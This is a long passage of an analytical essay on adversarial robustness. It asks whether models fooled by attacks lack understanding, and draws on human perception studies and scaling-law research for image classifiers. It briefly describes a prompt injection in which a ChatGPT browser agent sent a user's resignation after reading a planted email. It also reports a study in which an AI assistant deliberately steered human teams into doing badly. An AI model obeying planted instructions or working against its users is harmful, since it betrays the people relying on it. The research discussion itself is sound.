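Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, which is what a creature knows, and performance, which is what it does. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people should apply it to machines before drawing conclusions from their strange mistakes. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer when psychologists show them an object floating without support, as if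 surprised. They have the knowledge, but poor control of their hands hides it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the same distinction to ask how to compare language models with people fairly.

A fair test can also confirm that the knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone describes a similar case in machines. Researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. All nine scored at or near chance, and no difference in the testing conditions seemed to explain the gap.

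Many networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Networks trained on images in which texture was useless relied on shape instead and classified the picture as a cat. The networks had been able to learn shape before, but their earlier training had never required it. Fragile features may be similar, since a network can learn to do without them if its training penalises their use.

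The distinction between lacking knowledge and failing to use it matters little for security, because a successful attack does the same harm either way. It can also become an excuse, because without a separate test for the knowledge, anyone can claim that a model had it and failed to use it.

### Where the premise fits

The premise that being fooled shows a lack of understanding fits best when a model also fails without an attacker. For example, some classifiers make mistakes in random noise, and KataGo has trouble with counting. Attackers would have less to exploit in a model that overcame these weaknesses.

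Being fooled through fragile features shows a lack of understanding only if "understanding" includes sharing people's sense of which changes matter, which training for accuracy does not teach. A jailbreak does not show a lack of understanding when the model can recognise the request as harmful and answers it anyway. Even if scale gave models all the understanding they lack, some attacks would still work.

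Prompt injection is harder to classify. When the ChatGPT browser sent its user's resignation to the chief executive, it may have mistaken the planted email for the user's own instructions, or it may have been able to tell them apart and followed the email anyway. Researchers could test this by showing the model the same messages in a separate conversation and asking who wrote each instruction. If it answered correctly, a better understanding of email would probably not have stopped the attack.

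## How robust people are, and what that proves

The argument's second premise is that people understand such tasks and are hard to fool, so robustness comes with understanding. Nobody mistakes a barely altered photograph of a dog for an ostrich, and experiments mostly support the idea that people can resist tiny changes to an image. At most, this shows that a system can resist such changes. Nobody has tested whether people could resist an attacker with the freedom that attackers on models have. Even if they could, something other than their understanding might be protecting them.

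In theory, people should have adversarial examples too, because the theorem that Ford and colleagues used applies to any classifier that makes mistakes in random noise, and people sometimes make such mistakes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that such examples may be inevitable for people, though they need not be the same ones that fool networks.

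### Images that fool people in a hurry

The usual attacks require calculating how each pixel affects a network's output, which nobody can do for a brain. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, instead used the fact that an attack on one network often works on others. They gave ten networks an extra layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does, searched for image changes that fooled all ten at once, and tested the altered images on 38 people.

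Each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and the participant chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The changes were small but visible, at 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its strength but made it almost harmless to networks. Some participants worked on more than one pair of labels, and accuracy was lower on the attacked images than on the controls in 61 of the 91 combinations of participant and pair. Veerabadran and colleagues put the rise in errors for this design at 4 to 9 percentage points.

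In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see a picture of an aeroplane, altered to push networks towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People picked the attacker's label more than half the time, so the changes did more than make the picture harder to recognise.

People who could look for as long as they liked were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. A longer look allows slower processing, in which signals pass back and forth between brain areas, and this may make people truly robust. Or people may remain just as vulnerable, but to attacks that researchers cannot find using these networks, which lack such feedback.

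### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and made the changes smaller. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side. The researchers had altered one copy so that networks would classify it as, for example, a cat, and the other so that networks would classify it as a truck. The limit on how far any colour value could change ranged from 2 to 16 steps out of 255. Participants were asked which copy looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed a vase. According to Google DeepMind (2024), which employed some of the researchers, participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

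The attack still shifted people's choices in the intended direction. With changes of only 2 steps, people made the intended choice 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. When people had to classify a single altered image, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps. These results are good evidence that a system can recognise objects well and resist tiny changes.

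Some of that resistance is unrelated to understanding. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that the changes in some famous adversarial images are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. A person looking at such an image sees the original picture, while the network receives different numbers. Even when the screen shows the changes, the eye may not detect them.

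People's answers are also less constrained. Zhou and Firestone say that a person can think a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it *is* one, whereas an image classifier has to pick the best label from its list. They showed 1,800 people images that had fooled networks and, in most of the experiments, asked them to guess the network's label. In the first experiment, the images were odd patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel. People chose AlexNet's label over a random alternative 74% of the time.

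*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found much weaker agreement between people and the network. When people could choose from all 48 labels, they matched the network on only about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half. The study then tested ten of the patterns with four labels each. People matched the network 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the wrong labels also fitted the pattern's obvious features, such as a bright orange curve. That is barely above the 25% expected by chance, which indicates that people had mostly been guessing from colour and shape.

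### Better attacks find more failures

All these attacks came from networks that were poor models of human vision. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used adversarially trained networks, whose internal responses are closer to those of the primate visual system. They showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

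With the largest image changes in the main tests, people no longer named the original category in about 90% of answers. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Changes of the same size designed with an *ordinary* network had almost no effect, so a researcher who had tried only ordinary networks would have concluded that people were immune.

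How impressive this is depends on whether the altered picture still shows a dog. The changes had a total size (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 30, or roughly 20 steps out of 255 for each colour value. Two photographs typically differ by 130 on the same scale. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, cite earlier work showing that a total size above about 20 is enough to paste in another object, and a person who reports a pasted-in cat has not made a mistake. But blending in photographs of the target category under the same limit did not work when Gaziv's team tried it. The successful images partly mislead people and partly show them something new, so they are weaker evidence of human error than the 90% suggests.

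Guo and colleagues looked for weaknesses in a region of a monkey's visual cortex that helps it recognise objects. They fitted a network to the responses at 21 recording sites, used it to design small image changes that would alter each site's activity, and tested them on the monkey. Over six days, they refitted the network and tried again. The smallest changes tested on the sixth day had 2.7 times the effect of those tested on the second.

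Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, relative to their normal range of activity, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The true gap between those two networks and the sites may be larger, because the researchers had full access to the networks but only an approximate model of the brain. Yet when people compared an original image with one that had the smallest alteration, they judged correctly whether the two differed only 51% of the time, which is about chance.

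The results come from more than one animal. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on three monkeys in which nearly invisible changes raised activity at chosen sites and left the other recorded sites mostly unaffected.

Primates recognise objects reliably even though their neurons are easy to disturb. Guo's team suggests that either recognition is less robust than it seems or some later stage of processing corrects the errors. Either way, the adversarially trained networks matched the neurons' robustness without understanding the world as a monkey or a person does.

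### What an attacker can do to a model but not to a person

An attacker with white-box access to a network can reset it to exactly the same state after every attempt and run thousands of identical copies at once. Neither is possible with a person. At two seconds per image, a million trials would take one person 69 eight-hour days, and that person would get tired and start to recognise the tricks. Even Guo's team, with electrodes in a monkey's brain and sessions of about five hours, had only about 100,000 samples to fit their model by the last day.

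An attacker may not need full access, though. In *Learning to Lie*, described below, a model fitted to human behaviour was enough to guide attacks. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that images on the boundary between two of a network's categories often look different to different people, and that a little data from one person is enough to fit a network to that person's judgements.

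Unequal access does not explain the whole difference between people and networks. In the experiment with side-by-side photographs, the researchers made the images without access to either the network they tested or the participants' brains. The network still gave the answer the attack was designed to produce far more often than the participants did. A defender of the premise can fairly say that people are more robust against this attack, although the tested network was probably much more like the networks used to design the images than a brain is.

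### A grandmaster who forgets

A hypothetical chess match illustrates how much access matters when understanding stays the same. Ingrid, a grandmaster, forgets each game as soon as it ends. Her opponent, Colin, is a club player who would normally beat her once in 10,000 games. Before the match that counts, he may play her a million times, and he remembers every game.

Colin will win about 100 of these rehearsals. If Ingrid always plays the same move in the same position, he can repeat one of those games move for move and be certain to win. If she instead repeats each earlier move with a probability of 90%, the chance that she repeats all 40 moves of a game is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. That is still about 150 times Colin's normal chance of winning, and he can also prepare for the moves she is most likely to play instead.

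If Ingrid could remember, she would lose once, study the game and avoid that line. She understands chess equally well at the start of both stories, but only with memory can she use one defeat to prevent the next.

A reasonable objection is that Colin would probably win by a deep combination or after a rare lapse, whereas KataGo made much cruder mistakes. The thought experiment shows that an expert can be exploited, but not that she would fail so badly. However, we don't know how badly Ingrid would fail. A million rehearsals might reveal a kind of position that she absurdly misjudges, and nobody has ever searched a human player's game for weaknesses this thoroughly.

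### Illusions and confidence tricks

People have weaknesses that others can exploit. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that people can see in two ways, and a slight change to the drawing can determine which one they see. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* compares this with adversarial examples in AI systems. Illusions can also persist after people understand them. Someone who has measured two lines may correctly say that they are equal but still see one as longer.

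Confidence tricks target judgement rather than vision. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* describes how mental shortcuts lead people into predictable errors, which others can exploit for profit. Fraudsters find these weaknesses slowly, by trial and error on real victims, but a computer can do some of the searching for them.

*AIs influence on human decision making*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a study by Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan. They used neural-network models of human choice to generate opponents that steer people towards the behaviour an attacker wants, much as an adversarial policy exploits a Go program. The opponents worked in three experiments, in which people chose between actions, held back a response or made social decisions.

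In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant worked normally with teams of people for ten rounds and then spent 15 rounds trying to make them do badly. The 25 teams ended with lower scores on average than expected from their first ten rounds. The assistant did more damage when its model of human behavior was learned from data than when it was based on cognitive theory, although each version was tested on only about a dozen teams.

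A weakness found in an AI model can also carry over to people when the changes to an image are easy to see. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) repeatedly edited photographs of products, houses, hotels and job candidates until an AI judge preferred them. The edits kept the main subject but changed things such as lighting, background or clothes. When people compared the images, they picked the originals about 30% of the time and the final versions 62% to 68% of the time. This shows that an attacker can influence people by practising on a machine, although the people's choices were not necessarily mistakes, because some edits added furniture or other features that a customer might reasonably want.

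A natural reply is that people notice when something is wrong, learn from it and recover. *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025) observes that a few conspicuous errors can quickly make people stop trusting an AI assistant, which limits what an attacker can achieve through it. People also improve with practice. Over the course of one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, participants became more accurate at matching labels to images that looked like television static.

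This reply is right that a person can hang up on a fraudster or ask a friend, while a model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones may face the same trick a million times. But on this account, people are robust because they have memory, suspicion and the freedom to walk away. Developers could give a model some of the same protection by keeping records of attacks and blocking users who repeatedly attempt them, without improving the model's understanding of the task.

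Recovery also mainly protects the person who has learned from being fooled. A fraudster can move on to someone who has never heard of the trick, which is partly why old frauds still work. An attack that succeeds on one copy of a model may work on every copy, but the developer can then fix them all at once. So people's ability to recover does not show that they could withstand unrestricted attack, and the success of ordinary fraudsters suggests they could not.

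### Whether understanding is what protects people

Even if people are much more robust than models, they differ from models in many ways besides how much they understand. Veerabadran and colleagues list four that might explain why their attack affected people so little. People learn from richer experience than collections of still photographs, use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, and perceive a three-dimensional scene made up of separate things. Their brains also have many feedback connections, which common image networks lack.

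Some of these differences would support the argument for scale. Richer experience resembles more and better training data, and a model that perceives separate objects in space arguably understands a scene better. But feedback connections are part of a network's design, and making a network larger would not add them.

Another difference is that biological neurons respond with some randomness. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that similar randomness makes models of vision and hearing harder to attack. It also describes a trade-off between this robustness and performance on unattacked inputs. Adding noise to a network gives it no more information about dogs, so robustness here increases without a gain in understanding.

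The best support for the premise comes from networks trained to imitate the brain. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports on image networks trained to match their internal responses to recordings from seven areas of the human visual system. Alignment with later areas, which are more involved in recognising objects, made networks harder to attack than alignment with early ones. Networks aligned with random signals, or with brain responses to the wrong pictures, were easier to attack. This suggests that representing images as people do helps networks resist attack. But these networks got their representations from brain recordings, so the result does not show that a network would develop them just by becoming better at its task.

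Robustness can also increase without human-like judgement. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust image classifiers and generated 1,008 pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The disagreeing classifiers matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

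The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they look. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so one of them had to agree with each person and the average was bound to be about 50%. Results from 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. On average, these classifiers agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, whereas two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training had made these classifiers more robust, but they still sorted pictures differently from people.

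A better test of the premise would compare people with similar brains but different knowledge, such as radiologists and laypeople looking at X-rays. If understanding is what makes people robust, radiologists should be much harder to fool with altered X-rays, given the same number of attempts by the attacker and the same time to look. The image experiments above used categories the participants already knew, such as dogs and bottles, so they cannot show whether knowing more would have helped.

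## Size and robustness in image classifiers

The argument's third premise is that scale supplies the understanding that fooled models lack. The longest record of evidence on this premise comes from image classifiers, because researchers have attacked them under nearly the same rules for years. Theorists have also studied how large a network must be to resist small changes to its input.

### How large a smooth network must be

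Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network can be too small to be robust. They measure robustness by the network's Lipschitz constant (here called its sensitivity), which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If a network outputs +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog" and has a sensitivity of 2, an attacker has to change a picture by at least half a unit to bring the output from +1 down to 0.

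Suppose there are n training examples, each a list of d numbers, and the network has p parameters. By a classical rule of thumb, fitting n examples takes about n parameters, one unknown per equation. Bubeck and Sellke show that, under certain assumptions, any network that fits the examples closely has a sensitivity of at least about

√(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Keeping the sensitivity near 1 therefore takes about nd parameters, which is d times as many as fitting the examples.

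MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. A network with a million parameters that fits them closely has a sensitivity of at least √47, or about 6.9. The minimum falls to 1 with 47 million parameters and to about 0.7 with 100 million.

The proof relies on the fact that in high dimensions, a smooth function is almost constant on randomly drawn inputs. For many kinds of data, the chance that a function with sensitivity L differs from its average by t or more is at most

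2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that depends on the data. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the data have this property, which is called isoperimetry. Now give the examples random labels of +1 and −1. A function that fits them has to be far from its average on many of the examples, so the chance that one particular function happens to fit all n is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. The chance that any of them fits is then at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L². Solving for L gives the formula.

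The theorem depends on randomness in the labels. It covers only networks that fit their training data more closely than this noise should allow, which means they have memorised some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke mention that the theorem's conclusion might not apply if a developer stops training earlier.

The theorem also gives only a minimum size. A network with a hundred million parameters can fit the digits smoothly, and Bubeck and Sellke describe how to build a smooth fit of about the minimum size by placing a small bump around each example. But ordinary training need not find a smooth fit, and a huge network can be as sensitive as a tiny one. The theorem therefore shows that size is necessary for this kind of robustness, but not that size is enough. It gives some support to people who dismiss KataGo as too small to be a fair test, but none to the claim that a larger KataGo would be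 robust.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with earlier experiments in which adversarially trained networks of different sizes classified MNIST digits. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. Both sizes are far below the 47 million parameters the formula gives if digits vary in 784 independent ways, but they probably vary in many fewer. If the true number is between 15 and 150, the formula gives one to ten million parameters, which is much closer to the experimental results.

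The same reasoning suggests that a robust classifier for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks people had trained for this had between 100 million and a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative", but they raise the possibility that robust ImageNet models do not exist simply because the networks are too small. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect scale to improve robustness.

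This result depends heavily on the assumption that the data satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that without it, about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. *Does Order Matter* (2026), in a survey of later work, mentions a minimum sensitivity for general data that grows only as n^(1/d). For MNIST that is 60,000^(1/784), or about 1.01, which hardly constrains anything. On the other hand, researchers have extended the original law from squared error, which Bubeck and Sellke mainly used, to losses commonly used to train classifiers.

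### Resisting attacks on new examples

A network that fits its training examples smoothly may still be easy to fool on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how many examples are needed to avoid this. In their main example, a classifier must tell apart two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions. It can reach high ordinary accuracy after training on a single example. To stay accurate when every coordinate can be changed slightly, it needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, whatever the learning method. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388.

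This result is encouraging for the scaling argument, since scaling includes adding data. In the cloud example, a simple averaging rule becomes robust once it has enough data, without adversarial training. But the clouds are far simpler than photographs, and the best rule for separating them is already known to be linear.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) report a much less encouraging result in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. For some kinds of data, a network of moderate size can resist every allowed attack on its training examples, but resisting attacks on new examples requires a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the input dimension d. This can happen even when a linear boundary separates the two classes, which makes ordinary accuracy easy to achieve. If the data vary in only k independent ways, the number of parameters grows exponentially with k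 instead, and could be far smaller. The proof shows that such data exist, but photographs may be easier to classify robustly.

The title of Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, suggests that theory has settled the matter in favour of scale, but the result is narrow. It concerns a single-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) with a simplified attention mechanism, which sees N worked examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the next answer. The attacker doesn't alter an input. Instead, the attacker shifts the distribution from which the regression problems come, by a distance of at most ρ. The extra error this causes is at most

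C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N,

where m is a measure of the network's size and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the largest shift the network can safely withstand grows as √m, so a network four times as large could withstand a shift twice as large.

In simulations with m between 4 and 1,024, the safe shift grew as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5. But the second term in the formula does not shrink as m grows, so with a fixed number of examples, the shift it guarantees to be safe must eventually stop growing, however large the network. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and describe the agreement with their theory as only qualitative. These results are not evidence about small changes to photographs.

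### Better accuracy without adversarial training

If the strong version of the argument is right, classifiers will become robust as developers train them for ordinary accuracy. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, an attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Researchers run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, within this limit and report robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might lower this share.

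Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that one ordinary network classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

They also started from random noise and changed the pixels until a network assigned more than 90% probability to a class such as "cat". After repeating this many times, they estimated that the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If the images that a network classifies as "cat" extend in almost every direction, every picture is close to one of them.

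Training on a huge and varied collection of images did not change this. OpenAI trained its CLIP model on such a collection, with captions, to judge how well a text matches a picture. Images that CLIP rated as an excellent match for a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, and the figure was about the same for a string of random letters.

Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust were far from the figure for real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues believe that networks cannot become robust until these numbers fall to human levels. That conclusion may be too strong. Each search began from a different noise image, so if a tiny change could make a network classify any noise image as a cat, the results would be as varied as the noise. The measurement may therefore partly measure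 how easily the network is fooled, which would make the correlation with robust accuracy less surprising.

The best evidence for the strong version comes from *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested 283 ImageNet classifiers, nearly all trained without any defence against attacks. For each network, they searched for the smallest change to each of 1,000 photographs that would alter its answer. More accurate networks tended to require larger changes, with a correlation of 0.70. The most accurate, a very large network that classified 89.57% of ordinary images correctly, required changes about as large as some smaller, adversarially trained networks did, and was about 22 percentage points more accurate than they were.

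This is a real gain in robustness that nobody had trained for. It is hard to say how much came from scale, because the networks also differed in design and training data, and one family of designs (vision transformers) took larger changes to fool than another. The gain may also be smaller than it looks. To test so many networks, Linsley and colleagues used a quick attack with only three steps at each size of change. A slower attack might have found smaller changes that worked, especially on the networks that seemed hardest to fool. However, a very small check with a stronger attack showed a similar pattern.

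The networks had become harder to fool in that an attacker had to change an image more, but when attackers were free to make those changes, every attack succeeded on every image and every network.

The same study found that attacks on more accurate networks tended to focus less on the parts of a photograph that people find useful for recognising the object, such as an animal's face. Linsley and colleagues compared maps of these parts with the parts that the attack changed. The correlation between the two was 0.38 for a moderately accurate network (78.98%) and −0.15 for the most accurate one, so the attack on the latter fell mostly on parts that people consider unimportant. Across all the networks, the correlation between accuracy and this agreement was −0.53.

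If an attacker has to distort a monkey's face to fool a network, people will also find the monkey harder to recognise, so the network's mistake is at least understandable. People will still see a monkey if the attacker only needs to alter the background. The more accurate networks needed larger changes but failed in less human ways, which we would not expect if they were acquiring a human understanding of the objects.

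Linsley and colleagues improved the agreement by penalizing networks during training for relying on different parts of the image from those that people use. Fooling one of these networks took changes 61% as large as those needed to fool an adversarially trained network of similar design, but the penalized network was 14 points more accurate. Attacks on it also fell on the parts that people use. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that networks will use whatever predicts the label unless training discourages it. The improvement took dedicated work, so it does not support the strong version of the argument.

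### Scaling up adversarial training

With adversarial training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. Many of the best results came from large networks that industrial laboratories had trained at great expense. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) investigated how much further more compute could raise robust accuracy. They adversarially trained 320 networks with between 36 million and 266 million parameters, varying the method, the length of training and whether the training set included a million computer-generated images. They then fitted a curve to the results of the most robust network at each level of compute.

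Robust accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Raising the best result from 60.14% to 90% would take about 10^17.5 times as much compute. This figure is rough because the exponent is rounded. An exponent of 0.015 would make it about 10^12, and 0.005 would make it about 10^35. Even the smallest of these increases would be far too expensive.

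The study's networks covered only a hundredfold range of compute, so any forecast is a long extrapolation. Debenedetti and colleagues also could not reproduce the earlier results they were building on. They got 59.92% with what they believed was the same method, while the original researchers had reported 63.58%. That 3.7-point difference is larger than the gain their curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. They also found that compute helped more when the training set included the generated images, so a million of them may have been too few.

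Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more generated images. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images each, and measured how the quality of the generated images affected the results. For images of a given quality, their main formula for the error (more exactly, the loss that training tries to reduce) is

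L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Increasing N shrinks the first term and increasing D shrinks the second, but E remains however large both become.

According to the formula, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With about the same compute, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%, about a point higher than the 267-million-parameter record-holder. So a larger network is not always more robust, even with the same kind of robustness training. With more compute and 500 million training images, Bartoldson and colleagues reached a new record of 73.71%.

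They forecast that even with unlimited images of perfect quality, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, which they estimate to be human performance. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times the compute they used for their record network. They estimate that 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time would need 3,000 years to do this.

The forecast assumes that the formula holds far beyond the range in which Bartoldson and colleagues tested it, and that nobody finds a better method. They expect better training methods and network designs to help. But the argument for scale is that size will make such inventions unnecessary, and the forecast implies that nobody could afford the size required with the methods of 2024.

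### When the attack changes the right answer

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why their formula predicted a limit of 90% rather than 100%. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network, and were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would also have labelled correctly the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their overall score would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted limit.

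Some of the attacked images no longer showed the original object. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and a change of 8 steps in every colour value can be enough to make one look like a different object. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 attacked images as invalid because too few of their four judges (the three people and GPT-4) could identify the original object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

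When an attack changes an image's correct label, a reasonable answer is marked wrong because it is still scored against the original label. Some of the measured vulnerability is therefore a fault in the benchmark, and better understanding would not remove it.

But the invalid images explain little of the gap between the network and people. When Bartoldson and colleagues left them out, the network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people rose from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points.

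The human figure also has weaknesses. It comes from three members of a research team, a small and unusual sample, and assumes that people would make no mistakes on the images the network got right, which favours the humans. Most importantly, the attacks were aimed at the network, so people's answers show only whether the original object was still recognisable, not how people would do against changes designed to fool *them*.

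GPT-4 correctly classified 44% of the images that had fooled the network. This is also a weak comparison, because the attacks were not designed for GPT-4.

### The records in 2026

These scaling studies are two to three years old, and the CIFAR-10 record has hardly improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on RobustBench, the main public ranking, with the best models trained only for ordinary accuracy. The table gives the most robust model for each of three image collections. CIFAR-100 has small images like those in CIFAR-10, but 100 classes instead of ten.

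| Images | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy under attack | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model has the same network design as Bartoldson and colleagues' model, and uses a technique applied after training to increase robustness. It scores only 1.6 points above their record. It still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, while the best ordinary model misclassifies one unattacked image in 200.

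The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. The lack of progress since then may be partly because many researchers have moved on to language models, so 75% may not be the most that anyone could achieve with the resources of 2026.

Progress on ImageNet has been faster, and scale has contributed to it. A billion-parameter model, adversarially trained on more than a billion images, reached a robust accuracy of 71.0%. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2025, reports 71.54% using larger models and generated images. Both figures are well above the best in the public ranking. A billion parameters is at most a tenth of what Bubeck and Sellke speculatively estimated ImageNet requires, so their estimate remains untested.

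The four ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues tested show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. All had adversarial training against changes of the same size. The smallest, with 44.5 million parameters, had a robust accuracy of 42.2%. One with 86.6 million reached 49.7%, and two with just under 200 million reached 60.1% and 62.3%. Ordinary accuracy rose in the same order, from 71.0% to 79.7%. However, the smallest network's training was shorter and simpler, so the 20-point difference in robust accuracy cannot be attributed to size alone.

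Bunzel also compared the accuracy of robust and ordinary models on unattacked images. On ImageNet, robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the average gap was 7.9 points among the robust models that had an exact match. None of the 186 robust models he examined was as accurate as the best ordinary model on the same dataset. The gap has narrowed over the years, which fits the view that greater capability can offset the accuracy lost to robustness.

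These scores apply only to the attacks that researchers tested. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, gave attackers a larger limit of 16 steps per colour value but no access to the target. The attackers had to design their changes on other, smaller networks and hope that they would carry over. When those smaller networks had undergone adversarial training, the changes reduced the accuracy of larger adversarially trained networks to 13.16% on average. Changes designed on ordinary networks left it at 48.09%. The defence that makes a network harder to attack thus also makes it a better tool for attacking others, and the targets' larger size did not save them. (The researchers used a cheap form of adversarial training, so the strongest models might hold up better.)

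### Which version the image record supports

The strong version has some support from the finding that attackers must make larger changes to images to fool more accurate ImageNet networks. If that trend continued far enough, ordinary training might make attacks easy for a person to see, but so far it has not made them fail. Ordinary training has raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to almost 100%, while the best robust accuracy on it is 75%, which developers reached only by training against attacks.

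A defender can fairly reply that these classifiers are tiny compared with language models, and that a network large enough to understand the world might be more robust. Nobody has ruled this out. But CLIP learned from a far broader range of images than CIFAR-10 or ImageNet contains, and it could still give very high scores to images that made no sense to people. Ordinary accuracy on small images is also already close to its maximum, so any further gain in understanding that made these networks robust would barely raise their ordinary test scores.

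The evidence supports the middle version better. Larger networks and more data have repeatedly made adversarial training more effective, and on ImageNet these gains may not have reached their limit. Whether this works "well enough" depends on the use. A spam filter for images might be useful at 75% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose which picture to submit needs only one from the other 25%. On CIFAR-10, each further gain also takes so much more compute than the last that developers would need better methods as well as bigger networks. Howe and colleagues, who study language models, conclude from the scaling studies that scale alone is not a full solution, at least for images.

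The evidence for the weak version is suggestive. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem shows that size is necessary for robustness under its assumptions, and among networks with similar robustness training, the more accurate ones have usually been harder to fool. But size is not the same as capability, and a smaller network can be more robust than a larger one if it has enough data. The 79-million-parameter network beat one more than three times its size by learning from more images.

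## Superhuman Go programs that a weaker player can beat

Image classifiers match people at some tasks but do not consistently outperform them, so their failures under attack could still reflect a lack of capability. Go programs allow a clearer test because they play ordinary games better than any human. Before 2022, researchers had mostly trained adversarial policies against simulated robots with less than human skill, which may have lost because they were weak. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo to test a superhuman target. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, partly because Go is a contest and KataGo learned it by playing against an opponent.

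### How Go and KataGo work

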